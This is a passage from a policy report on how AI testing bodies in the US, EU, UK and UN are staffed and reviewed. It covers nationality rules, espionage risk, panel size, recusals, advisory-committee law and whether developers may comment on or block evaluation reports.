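| CAISI, as an employee | Normally no, with a possible exception if she is seeking citizenship | Yes |
| The NSA's classified tests | In practice, no | Yes, if she gets a clearance |
| Working group under the TEST AI Act, if it became law | No | Yes |
| Britain's AI Security Institute, technical post | Yes, though some posts need vetting and years of residence | The same |
| EU Scientific Panel | One of at most 12 outside seats | The same |
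| UN panel | One of at most two Chinese seats | One of at most two American seats |
| Private evaluator | Up to the evaluator, unless export controls cut off her access | Yes |

Her skills and loyalties are the same in both columns, but her legal tie to a state differs, and for the American bodies that difference decides almost everything.

### Spies, stolen models and sovereignty

The worry about espionage is well founded. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. An honest Chinese researcher might therefore face pressure that a Dutch one would not, especially if her family lived in China.

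A government testing office would be an attractive target. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the June order could concentrate sensitive model details and cyber threat data in federal systems, which malicious actors might attack. A tester may also learn the weaknesses of every leading model, while a company's engineer can usually steal only that company's secrets.

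Developers may also withhold their models if they distrust the testers. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, according to a New York Times report cited in Semafor's *Debatable*. If an American testing body had Chinese or Russian members, companies might stop volunteering their models.

Europe's quota has more to do with sovereignty. The Scientific Panel advises on enforcing EU law, and its alerts can lead to costly obligations for a company. Europeans could reasonably object if most of the panel were foreigners, as they would to a foreign majority on a national court. Most of the companies the panel discusses are American, so a large American contingent would look especially odd.

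These arguments best support banning foreigners from access to the classified benchmark, because a leaked copy would be worthless as a test and might contain working attacks. They are weaker for ordinary access to a model, because most outside testers send it prompts, much as customers do, and don't receive a copy they could steal. The companies keep the complete models and employ many foreign nationals, so a spy would gain more by working for one of them, as Ding's case shows.

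Some spies are citizens of the country they betray. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI were born in the United States and held high-level clearances, and they sold secrets to Moscow for years. A nationality rule reduces one kind of risk but does not address greed, resentment or blackmail. A testing body that relied on it might pay too little attention to measures that catch spies of any nationality, such as logging who opens which file.

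### The foreigners a testing body would lose

Foreign-born researchers make up a large part of the American AI workforce. In 2024 MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, estimated that 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The estimate is based on authors at a major AI conference in 2022, so the shares may have changed.

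These figures overstate how many people a citizenship rule excludes, because many of the researchers have since become US citizens. But those who have not are disproportionately young, and young researchers do much of the practical work of testing models. CAISI also needs people who would take the job despite the pay. Some foreign researchers probably would, but CAISI has to turn most foreign researchers away.

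A rule based only on citizenship also treats people differently according to where they were born. American law limits how many employment-based green cards can go each year to people born in any one country, and immigrants must normally hold a green card for five years before applying for citizenship. An engineer born in India can wait more than ten years for the card, while one born in Norway with the same qualifications and employer might get it quickly. The rule can therefore keep the Indian engineer out of government testing for most of her career.

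Naturalised citizens can also face suspicion. In 2021 prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a Chinese-born engineer at MIT who had been an American citizen for two decades, with hiding his links to China from a government agency that funded his research. They dropped the case a year later. The Justice Department then ended the programme behind such cases, partly because it had given the impression that officials held people of Chinese origin to a different standard. A clearance process that focuses on foreign relatives could easily give the same impression.

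Checks on conduct would be fairer than nationality rules, and for much of the work they would probably be safer. A testing body can give each tester only the access her task requires, keep model files on machines she cannot copy from, and ask a colleague to approve unusual downloads. These measures cost money and slow the work, which matters to a centre as small as CAISI. They would also fail against a skilled spy who remembers what she reads, so they can't fully replace clearances for the most dangerous material.

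The last objection is that other governments may not believe the results. If the NSA classifies a Chinese model as dangerous in a secret process run only by Americans, Beijing has no reason to accept the finding, and even friendly governments would have to take it on trust. The same is true of an American finding that an American model is safe. The US Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* reports that 17 senators asked the president in September to negotiate an agreement with China that would include global standards for testing frontier models. Two governments cannot agree on such standards unless their experts are allowed to discuss them.

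### The Liccardo–Kiley bill

In September 2026, Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley, both of California, proposed a bill that would remove the legal barriers preventing American AI safety experts from holding narrowly defined discussions with Chinese counterparts, according to IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China*. Export-control law is probably one of these barriers, since explaining a controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it.

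The talks would cover loss of human control over AI systems, AI systems that depart from their intended purposes, major cyber-attacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Participants could not share companies' intellectual property, sensitive information about cybersecurity and national security, or anything that would help with distillation, the training of a smaller model to copy the abilities of a larger one. The State and Commerce departments would report to Congress on the negotiations every month.

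The bill would also authorise $100 million for CAISI, ten times its current annual budget, and have it bring together experts from industry, universities and civil society to write common testing standards. The bill wouldn't give Chinese experts seats at CAISI or access to American models. It restricts what people discuss, whereas the ban in the TEST AI Act restricts who can take part.

Liccardo argued that technical work has to start before political leaders can negotiate usefully, because both countries will need shared safety metrics and ways to verify compliance. "We don't talk to the Chinese because we trust them or agree with them," he said, and compared the talks to those with the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

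Other politicians had disagreed about such talks earlier in the year, when the administration was planning its own dialogue with China. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that a dialogue would probably involve intellectual property theft. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported the idea because the two countries face similar threats, and Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, wanted to see the details first.

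Blumenthal's worry is partly justified even with the list of forbidden topics. The most useful facts about a cyber test are often the sensitive ones, such as which attack worked and how many attempts it took. An expert who explains why a test is hard also reveals something about what American models can do. Officials would have to judge in advance which details are safe, and cautious officials might approve so little that the talks would be pointless.

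Experts from the two countries could still agree, without sharing secrets, on how long testers should spend trying to break a model's safeguards, how to tell whether a model has noticed that it is being tested, and what a report should contain. They could try the methods on an older model that anyone can download and see whether two teams get the same result. If the results matched, each government would have a better reason to take the other's tests seriously, even though neither would give the other's citizens access to its newest models.

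## Panel size and the balance of seats

A larger panel can cover more specialisms and keep working when some members have to stand aside. It is also harder for one faction to control, because a majority takes 31 votes on a panel of 60 and seven on a panel of 12. But a larger panel takes longer to convene and to agree on a text, and more people learn what a developer has told it in confidence.

### The limits and the reasons for them

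The European Commission capped the EU's Scientific Panel at 60 members. It wanted the panel to be small enough to work effectively and large enough to have diverse expertise. Within that cap, the Commission sets the number of members for each two-year term after consulting the national representatives on the European Artificial Intelligence Board. It chose the maximum for the first term and may revise the cap after seeing how the panel works in practice.

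The European Commission listed eight areas of expertise in its call for applications, including model evaluation, cyber-attacks and the measurement of computing power. Each applicant had to show expertise in at least one. An even spread would put seven or eight members in each area, but the call sets no minimum, so one area could have 20 experts and another only two. The country quotas also increase the size of the panel.

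A rapporteur and two contributors do most of the work on a typical task. Apart from expenses, the Commission pays only them, and only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members who investigate a model and draft an alert on their own initiative are not paid for that work, which may limit the panel's independence more than the number of seats does.

The UN panel is smaller. The General Assembly resolution that created it, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the number of seats at 40 without giving a reason. The United Nations' *FAQ* reports more than 2,600 applications, or about 65 for each seat.

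An earlier draft of the resolution had an advisory committee of 40 and an expert committee of 20. Morse and colleagues wanted the expert committee to oversee four working groups of 15 to 20 people, up to three of whom could have industry ties. Three people could not have blocked a group's report, because the proposal required a two-thirds majority, and blocking one in a group of 15 would have taken six.

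The General Assembly set no limit on members from industry apart from its cap of two members per affiliation. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counted four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. Four of the 40 members cannot carry a vote, but they could be half of a working group of eight, because the General Assembly left the working groups to the panel.

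The two panels' first months give little reason to think that size alone makes a panel slow. António Guterres told the UN panel's 40 members at their first meeting, in March 2026, that they were in a race against time, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. They published a preliminary report by early July, when governments were due to discuss it in Geneva. The EU panel's 60 members took office in June and were still deciding the scope of their first work on 23 November, according to the European Commission. They had no such deadline, and they had already helped write the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

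Procedure can slow a panel far more than size does. Oweke compares the UN panel's yearly reports with those of the UN's climate panel, which take six to seven years, partly because governments review the drafts and approve the summaries.

### Recusals on a panel of 12

Suppose a panel has 12 seats. Eight belong to specialists, two in each of four risk areas (cyber-attacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control). The other four belong to a chair and three generalists, such as a statistician. Each member has a 30% chance of having to stand aside when the panel discusses a particular developer, a rate near the middle of the range on the FDA's drug committees.

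If members' conflicts are independent, the chance that both biology specialists are excluded is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The chance that all four areas still have an expert is 0.91 to the fourth power, about 69%. The panel therefore has a 31% chance of lacking an expert in at least one area.

A panel of 30 with the same proportions would have 20 specialists, five in each area. The chance that all five in a given area are out is 0.3 to the fifth power, about 0.2%.

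| | 12 seats | 30 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in each area | 2 | 5 |
| Chance that a given area has nobody left | 9% | 0.2% |
| Chance that at least one of the four areas has nobody left | 31% | 1% |
| Chance that this happens for at least one of five developers | 85% | 5% |
| Chance that no more than half the members can take part | 12% | 2% |

The fourth row treats a member's ties to different developers as unrelated, which is a simplification.

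A 30-seat panel loses its advantage if the appointing officials use the seats to add specialisms. With two specialists in each of ten areas, the chance that some area has none left is 61%. If officials kept the small panel the same size but dropped the generalists and appointed three specialists in each area, its chance of having an area with none left would fall from 31% to about 10%, but no member would be there for the statistics.

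In practice, members' conflicts are often linked. Experts in a narrow field may share an employer or a funder, and if all five biology specialists worked for evaluators that the same developer hires, they might all have to stand aside at once. In the extreme case, if the specialists in each area always stand aside as a group, the chance of losing at least one area is 76% on either panel. The UN's limit of two members per affiliation makes such group withdrawals less likely, while the EU has no such limit.

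Another remedy is to appoint substitutes, like the FDA's temporary members. The EU has a reserve list of qualified applicants who did not get seats, but the regulation provides for using it only when a member leaves, so it would not help when a member has a conflict over one developer. The EU panel can hold hearings with outside experts, who could supply some of the missing expertise without voting.

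### Quorums and majorities

The regulation on the EU panel does not set a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to count. It lets the panel write its own voting rules, including a "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes if nobody objects in time.

Alerts have a stricter rule and need a majority of the panel's members. If that means a majority of all 60, each recusal has the same effect as a vote against the alert. For example, if 18 members recuse themselves because of ties to a developer, 31 of the remaining 42, or 74%, must vote for the alert. The panel would find it hardest to issue an alert about the company with the most ties to its members.

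Requests to a developer for information are less affected, because they need only a third of all members, or 20 of the 42 who remain. The Commission could fix the problem for alerts by counting only the members without a conflict, so that 22 votes would be enough. Setting a minimum as well would be sensible, so that a handful of people could not act for the whole panel.

### Outsiders on a government task force

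American bills have tended to propose smaller groups of outsiders. The TEST AI Act's working group, for example, would have at most seven seats for companies and universities.

Senator Michael Bennet introduced the *Assuring Safe, Secure, Ethical, and Stable Systems for AI Act* (S. 1356) in 2023, but the 118th Congress never passed it. The bill would have created a task force on AI and civil liberties, focused mostly on how the federal government uses AI. The task force would not have been a testing body, but the bill's rules on its seats are unusually detailed.

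Under the bill, the president would have appointed six to ten representatives of civil society, industry and academia. The other members would have been at least 24 named office-holders, nearly all of them federal officials, so the outsiders would have had between 20% and 29% of the seats. The bill did not divide the outsiders' seats among the three groups, so the president could have given most of them to industry.

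The outsiders could have had little effect on votes. A quorum was a majority of the members, 18 on a task force of 34, and the 24 office-holders could have met it alone. If a recommendation needed only a majority of those present, ten office-holders could have adopted one at a meeting of 18 without any outsider's support.

The task force's chair could also have borrowed staff from companies for up to 18 months, at the companies' expense. These staff would have been special government employees, subject to the criminal conflict-of-interest law. The outside members, whom the bill called "representatives", might have been exempt from that law, as representative members usually are. Borrowed staff could therefore have faced stricter rules than a voting member from the same company.

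The task force would have expired 18 months after it was set up, which was also the deadline for its final report.

### What "fairly balanced" means

The main US law on the balance of seats is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. It applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses a group to get advice and at least one member is not a federal employee. Such a committee needs a charter, normally renewed every two years, and must announce its meetings and hold them in public, with exceptions for matters such as classified information. Its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and the balance must suit the committee's functions. The Act sets no maximum size and does not fix any group's share of seats.

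Courts have mostly left the balance to the government. The members of President Reagan's survey of government costs were mostly corporate executives, and groups representing people on food aid sued because no member represented those people. In 1983 a federal appeals court ruled against the groups because the survey's job was to apply private-sector management methods to the government. In 1989 the same court rejected a complaint that a committee on bacteria in food had no consumer advocates. The three judges gave different reasons, and one thought the Act's wording was too vague for courts to enforce.

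Challenges under the Federal Advisory Committee Act sometimes succeed. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that a commission on policing under Attorney General William Barr violated the Act, partly because all its members came from law enforcement.

An AI panel's chances in court would probably depend on its task. An agency could reasonably appoint only engineers to advise CAISI on how many attempts a cyber test should allow. A panel of only engineers would be harder to defend if it advised on how much risk is acceptable before a model's release, because the people who would bear that risk also have a point of view.

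Balance is also different from independence. A committee of five company executives and five people paid to campaign against those companies could be balanced, even though every member has a conflict of interest. The EU's panel is independent but not balanced, because the European Commission put industry on the Advisory Forum instead.

A conflict-of-interest rule can upset the balance of seats. In 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists who held its research grants from its advisory committees, but not scientists with industry funding. Critics objected that this pushed out academics and left more room for industry. Federal courts ruled against the policy in 2020, mainly because the agency had not properly explained it. An AI testing body could make the same mistake if it excluded everyone with a government grant but accepted people with company funding.

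### Groups the Act does not cover

An agency cannot avoid the Act just by choosing another name, because the definition of an advisory committee includes a "task force" and a "panel". The group's structure matters more, and several structures fall outside the Act.

A group made up only of federal officials is exempt. In 2005 an appeals court applied this exemption to Vice President Cheney's energy task force, despite claims that industry lobbyists had taken part in its meetings. The court held that outsiders do not count as members unless they have a vote or a veto. On that reasoning, CAISI could invite staff from OpenAI and Anthropic to every meeting of a working group made up only of federal officials, without opening the meetings to the public or inviting anybody else.

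The government can also pay a contractor to assemble the experts. In 1999 the same court found that the Act did not cover a panel a contractor had chosen to review the Environmental Protection Agency's work on benzene. A testing office could hire a firm to assemble ten people to review its evaluation methods, and the public would have no right to attend their meetings.

In February 2024 the Commerce Department announced a consortium for the US AI Safety Institute, made up of more than 200 companies, universities and non-profits that do research together and with the agency. Members sign research agreements with NIST, so they are formally collaborators rather than an advisory committee, and the balance requirement probably does not apply. The number of seats is not fixed, so a company that joins does not take anyone's place. But a large company can assign a team to the work, while a civil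 rights group might have only one person available for an afternoon a week.

Congress can also write an exemption into a bill. S. 1356 would have let the task force's chair consult private organisations without following the Act.

These arrangements have legitimate uses. A committee normally announces its meetings at least 15 days ahead, and a developer may give testers only a few weeks with a model. But the arrangements that save those two weeks also keep the public from learning who was consulted, and the agency does not have to say whether it chose them for speed or for secrecy.

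### Small panels and large ones

Secrecy is a good argument for small panels, because the risk of a leak grows with every reader. As an invented example, if each person with access to a developer's documents had a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak would be 3% with three people, 11% with 12 and 45% with 60. The EU's rule that only the rapporteur and contributors see a developer's confidential files is sensible for this reason.

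A small panel also makes it clearer who is responsible. When three people sign an assessment, a reader knows whom to ask about a mistake. The UN panel's preliminary report included a note that "no member endorses every point". That is honest for a group of 40, but it means no one in particular has to defend a given sentence. Tucker and colleagues thought the report smoothed over disagreements that the panel should have described.

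The argument for large panels is partly that they can keep working when members recuse themselves, and partly that they are less prone to capture, meaning control by the interests they are supposed to judge. It is harder for a company to build ties with 31 people than with seven. Size protects less against the influence of a few prominent members. Tucker and colleagues also observed that the UN report's emphasis on the most advanced models and on catastrophe matched the research interests of some of the panel's best-known experts. They did not claim that those experts had steered the report, and advanced models might have come first in any reasonable ranking of priorities. Their proposals included recusal rules and more attention to balance in the teams that write the text.

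A large panel that works through teams of three can have much of the advantages of both large and small panels. Sixty members give the Commission a wide choice of people without conflicts, and a team of three can work fast and keep information confidential. But whoever chooses the three has a lot of influence. In the EU, the Commission chooses them in consultation with the panel's chair. Because the Commission also enforces the AI Act, it picks the people who will advise it on its own decisions. Members can bypass this selection by preparing an alert on their own initiative, but they aren't paid for that work.

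The Commission also gains influence from its power to renew a member's two-year term any number of times, because a member who wants to stay has a reason not to embarrass the AI Office. Members of the UN panel serve three years, from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029 according to Minkara. The resolution does not mention renewal, but the General Assembly may decide before those terms end whether the panel itself continues.

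Single terms of four years would remove the incentive to please whoever grants renewals, but would keep some members after their technical knowledge had become outdated. All terms on the EU panel also end together in 2028. If the Commission reappointed few members, it would have to start again with people who had never handled an alert. It could avoid this by renewing half the members for one year and half for two, and then replacing 30 at a time.

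## Review of results by government, industry and academia

A testing body with well-chosen members can still get a test wrong. Its software may contain a bug, or its staff may draw too strong a conclusion from a few runs. One safeguard is to have people from government, industry and universities review the results. The developer knows the model best, academics are used to finding flaws in experiments, and officials in other agencies may know which threats matter in practice.

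The TEST AI Act of 2025, the US bill with the ten-person working group, has the plainest version of this requirement. It would have NIST run a pilot programme of testbeds, which are facilities for controlled, repeatable tests. Under the Senate text, "stakeholders from government, the private sector, and academia" would review the results.

Reviewers can help choose what to test, check the method before anyone uses it, comment on a draft report, or approve the report for publication. Choosing the tests attracts the least attention but may matter most, because reviewers will have no results to examine for a risk that nobody tested, such as a model's ability to manipulate its users.

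Companies already comment on testing methods. In 2025 NIST outlined a standard for testing AI, which it planned to draft and then hand to the international standards bodies, where NIST would have no more influence than a typical contributor. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, asked in its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) for an appendix on the most advanced models, and referred NIST to the Forum's own technical reports for the practices to include.

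If NIST copied those practices unchanged, the companies' habits would become the guidance for testing their own models. But the companies have run more of these tests than almost anyone. The Forum also published its comments, so academics can read and dispute them.

### Commenting and blocking

A developer's right to comment on a draft can look like a right to block it, because in both cases the developer receives the draft and sends back changes. Comments preserve the testers' independence, since they give the testers information they lacked and leave the decision with them. A right to block compromises that independence because the company with the most to lose makes the decision.

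When the Government Accountability Office audits a US federal agency, it sends the agency a draft of its report, normally allows up to 30 days for a reply, and corrects mistakes. It then prints the agency's reply in the final report, which it publishes even if the agency objects.

A sponsor's right to block publication can delay unfavorable results. In 1987 the maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, hired Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with cheaper versions. Her contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent. She found that the cheaper drugs worked equally well. The company called the study flawed, although the university found only minor problems. In 1995 Dong withdrew an article that a leading medical journal had accepted, and the journal did not publish it until 1997.

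Blocking also makes the published reports misleading as a group. Suppose testers examine 100 models and find a serious problem in 20. If developers block the reports on 10 of those 20, the public sees 90 reports, of which 10 describe a serious problem. The apparent rate of serious problems falls from 20% to 11%, even though every published report is accurate.

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. METR disclosed both conditions at the top of the report.

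OpenAI seems to have used this kind of power lightly. After METR's report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts: details about OpenAI's assurances, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He wrote that they had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he thought the review reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight. A regulator that based a decision on such a report would be using it as formal oversight, and would need to know whether the developer could have blocked the report.

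METR's *Evaluation reports*, a list on its website, marks each report as a partnership or as having no company involvement. Of the 11 reports from September 2024 to November 2025, eight were partnerships. The other three covered only Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Anyone can download these models, so METR did not need the companies' approval to get access.

An evaluator can get early access to a model without needing the developer's approval to publish its results. SecureBio, for example, has independently published reports on models it tested before release, including GPT-5.5.

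### What government testers show developers

Britain's AI Security Institute does much of its checking before it receives a model. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, staff write the method, the scoring rules and a draft report in advance, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make. Research directors and outside advisers then review the plans. This makes it harder for testers to change the pass mark after seeing the scores, and saves time when a release is close.

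During the test, the institute wants regular discussions with the company staff who know the model best. It reports its findings to the company before release but does not reveal its full method, because a developer with the questions could train its model to answer them. For the same reason, it wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests. When it described these practices, it was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that might affect national security.

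A company can therefore point out errors in a British test, but it can only partly check the method behind a result it disputes. In its account, the institute does not mention a right for the company to stop publication.

Under its original approach, the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, kept the details of its methods confidential and aimed to publish a selection of its results. Its first results, in May 2024, covered five models from major companies and identified them only as red, purple, green, blue and yellow, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). Academics outside the institute could not have repeated the tests because they would not have known which models to use.

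The American terms are harder to establish. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes information-sharing that leads companies to improve their products voluntarily, but does not explain whether a company may correct a report or stop its publication. That question has mattered less since CAISI stopped publishing its research.

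By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Experts from across the government regularly give feedback through the TRAINS task force, which provides a form of government review. CAISI also shares information with developers, but the announcement describes no role for academics.

Testing is voluntary in both countries, so a company that cannot block a report can still withhold its next model, and the testers know this when they word their reports.

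### The TEST AI Act

The TEST AI Act would give companies and universities their clearest role at the start, when the working group decides what to measure. Within a year, the group would have to write a strategy identifying the necessary standards for reliability, performance, capability, interpretability (how well people can understand a system's workings), security, privacy, bias, and suitable uses. The strategy would also name the AI systems to start with and the metrics for judging the pilot programme.

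The bill sets no minimum for companies or universities, so the three officials who choose the outside members could probably appoint six company representatives and one professor. It does not reserve a seat for civil society.

Apart from the nationality ban, the bill has no conflict-of-interest rule for members. It calls them "representatives", so section 208 might not apply to them. A company that sells AI systems to the government could help decide which systems NIST tests first. The Federal Advisory Committee Act would probably apply, since the bill contains no exemption, and critics could cite the Act's balance requirement. The Commerce Department would also have to publish the strategy, so outsiders could see what the group had left out.

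The bill barely defines the later review of results. It doesn't specify who the stakeholders are, who picks them, whether they can see the records of each test, or whether NIST has to answer their criticisms. NIST could meet the requirement with a one-day workshop, or by sending the results to the companies that made the systems. Senator Jim Risch is one of the sponsors, and his office described the bill's approach as "transparent and collaborative" (Office of Senator Jim Risch, 2025). That description fits the strategy better than the review, which nobody would have to publish.

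The timetable is also tight. The two departments would have 180 days to sign an agreement, the Commerce Department another 90 to set up the working group, and the group a year to write its strategy. If each step took the full time allowed, NIST would have about 95 days left to build the testbeds before its own deadline, two years after enactment. NIST would have to report to Congress within 180 days of the first demonstration, so a useful review would have to fit into those six months.

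An earlier version of the TEST AI Act passed the Senate Commerce Committee but did not reach a floor vote, according to CDO Magazine (2025). The current bill goes further than the Liccardo–Kiley bill, which would have outside experts help write standards but not review results. The TEST AI Act's sponsors could make its outside review worth having by requiring NIST to attach the reviewers' comments to its report to Congress.

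### Experts and interested parties in the EU

The EU keeps the Scientific Panel's independent experts apart from the companies and interest groups on the Advisory Forum. The Forum advises the Commission and the member states' AI Board on many subjects, including technical standards.

According to the European Commission, the Forum has 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applications. Five public and standards bodies, including the EU's cybersecurity and fundamental rights agencies, have permanent seats. Members serve two-year terms, renewable once, and write opinions when the Board or the Commission asks for them.

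Neither the Forum nor the Scientific Panel brings government, industry and academia together to review test results. The Forum's members have no general right to see the AI Office's evaluations of a model, and the Scientific Panel's members may not work for the companies whose models are tested. EU law generally requires the Commission to hear a company before taking a formal measure against it, so a developer can argue that a test of its model was faulty, but it cannot veto the finding.

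A panel without industry members may learn late about a technical mistake that any company engineer could have spotted. It can reduce this risk by inviting company engineers to a hearing on methods before the AI Office uses them.

Article 67 of the AI Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 67 Advisory forum*, also requires the Forum's membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among its commercial members, smaller and larger companies.

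The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group with a seat on the Forum, doubts that the Commission achieved this balance. Its *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) points out that only 36 of the 174 members, about a fifth, represent organisations registered as non-profits. That figure could understate the non-commercial share, because academics can count as non-commercial even if their universities are not registered as non-profits, or overstate it, because trade associations are often non-profits too.

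ECNL's complaint about timing is stronger, because a right to comment is of little use if members take their seats after the decision. The Commission finished choosing members nine months after applications closed, so the Forum missed the consultations of early 2026, including those on the guidelines for high-risk systems. In April, 35 organisations and researchers asked the AI Office for a clear timetable, according to EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026). The Forum first met on 19 June.

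### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has the best-documented review procedure of these models. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The report summarises published research and does not run tests, so its reviewers rarely need secret information.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. Bengio appointed the writers and had the final decision on the report's scope, content and wording. An Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments met at least twice to comment on drafts. If its members could not agree, Bengio decided. Panel members then saw a near-final version, and those who still disagreed could have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

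Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar process for the second edition. Outside specialists first reviewed early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The panel gave "technical feedback only", and the writers had full discretion over the content.

The industry reviewers came from 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. None of the listed writers worked for a company that builds frontier models. The companies could therefore correct a description of their safety practices but not insist on a favourable one.

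The three categories of reviewer overlap. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, updated in July 2025, lists Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony, as Japan's nominee to the panel, while the American nominee was a Commerce Department lawyer. The 2026 edition lists NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, as a civil society reviewer. At least five of the civil society organisations that reviewed the draft, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, also had staff among its writers. Nothing suggests that people reviewed their own chapters, but the number of reviewing organisations overstates how many independent opinions the writers received.

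The procedure avoids negotiated wording by giving the chair a great deal of power. If Bengio misjudged a subject, the panel could make him print its objection but could not overrule him. The right to a footnote therefore matters a lot, but it is useful only if members are willing to disagree publicly with a famous scientist.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting a political council amend the UN panel's expert report by a two-thirds vote on each change. The council would then approve the final text by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds. The Initiative wanted governments to feel committed to the findings. But in a council of 40 governments, 27 could rewrite a sentence about the dangers of a model, and 14 could block publication of the whole report.

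That power might be tolerable for a general survey, which governments can ignore anyway. It would be much worse for a test of one company's model, because the company's home government could gather allies to soften the result.

### A disputed hacking test

Suppose a government team asks an unreleased model to break into a simulated company network. The model succeeds in 12 of 50 attempts, or 24%. The team treats the model as dangerous if it succeeds more than 10% of the time, a threshold that is classified.

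The developer reads the draft and objects that the testers left an administrator's password in an open file. The model used that password in seven of its 12 successes. Whether this is a mistake is partly a matter of judgement, since real companies also leave passwords exposed. Suppose the testers left it there by accident and therefore drop those seven attempts. The model's success rate is then five in 43, or about 12%.

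The developer's correction is accurate but one-sided, because the developer looked only for mistakes that made its model seem dangerous. METR had the same problem when it checked its estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human would need) that a model completes half the time. METR looked through failed attempts and removed seven problematic tasks, which raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, well within the original margin of error. METR described the procedure as highly biased because it had examined only the failures.

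An academic reviewer asks to see the model's failures as well. In three of them, the simulated network crashed before the model could finish. Without those, the model succeeded in five of 40 attempts, or 12.5%. She adds that dropping the password attempts may also be unfair, since the model might have found another way in. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 26%. The obvious remedy is to repair the network and rerun the test.

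The reviewer has no security clearance, so she cannot see the threshold, or the technique the model used in its five remaining successes. The table shows what each reviewer could check.

| Question | Developer | Academic without a clearance | Cleared expert from another agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model use the leftover password? | Yes, if the testers share the records | Yes, from edited records | Yes |
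| Are 40 valid attempts enough? | Only roughly, without the threshold | Only roughly, without the threshold | Yes |
| Could better tools have made the model more successful? | Best placed to know | Partly | Partly |
| Would the attack work on a real network? | Only if its own staff have clearances | No | Yes |

If all three reviewers had to approve the report, the academic would have to either sign a conclusion she had not been able to check or block it even though she had found nothing wrong with it. The developer would not need to object, because it could point out that the review was incomplete.

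Under a right to comment, the testing body could publish its report within days. The report would give the original and corrected counts, print the developer's objection, and state that the academic had checked the records but not the technique. The testing body could publish the results of the second test later. Readers would not learn everything the testers know, but they would know that the review was partial.

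An academic reviewer should state exactly which parts of the report she reviewed. "Reviewed by independent academics" on the cover would suggest that she had endorsed the classified conclusion. An expert with a security clearance at a national laboratory could review that conclusion, but might well depend on government funding.

### Rival companies as reviewers

The industry reviewers who understand an OpenAI result best may work for Google or Anthropic. They might exaggerate a flaw to delay a competitor's launch, or understate it in the hope of similar treatment when their own company's model is reviewed. The first study of the FDA's committees found that members with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker were more likely to vote for the drug, so it is at least as plausible that reviewers would understate a competitor's flaws as exaggerate them.

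A reviewer from industry would learn about a competitor's unreleased product. Her company could use what she learned, and sharing the information might raise problems under competition law. Removing names from the results would hardly help, because people in the industry generally know whose model is about to be released.

The International AI Safety Report avoids this problem because its industry reviewers comment on research that is mostly public. A testing body could similarly consult all the developers about its methods but show each result only to the company concerned. For an outside industry opinion on a result, it could ask companies that use AI models but don't build them. A bank's security staff, for example, would know whether a test's simulated network resembled a real one, and would want the result to be accurate.

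### Delay, diluted wording and trust

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. The British institute's lightest tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and the report. If a developer then had five working days to comment, the model might be released before the testers had read the reply.

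This is a reason to review methods early, as the British institute does, but a weaker reason to skip the review of results, because testers can warn the company and the relevant agencies on the day they find something dangerous. They can then spend another week or two reviewing the public version.

Diluted wording is harder to prevent. Reviewers who have to agree on a text can usually do so by making it vaguer. "The model broke into the network in five of 40 valid attempts" might become "the model showed some cyber capability under certain conditions", which is too vague to dispute or to use. The testing body can resist this more easily if it has to consider reviewers' comments but doesn't need their agreement, though an official who wants to avoid arguments may still accept too many changes.

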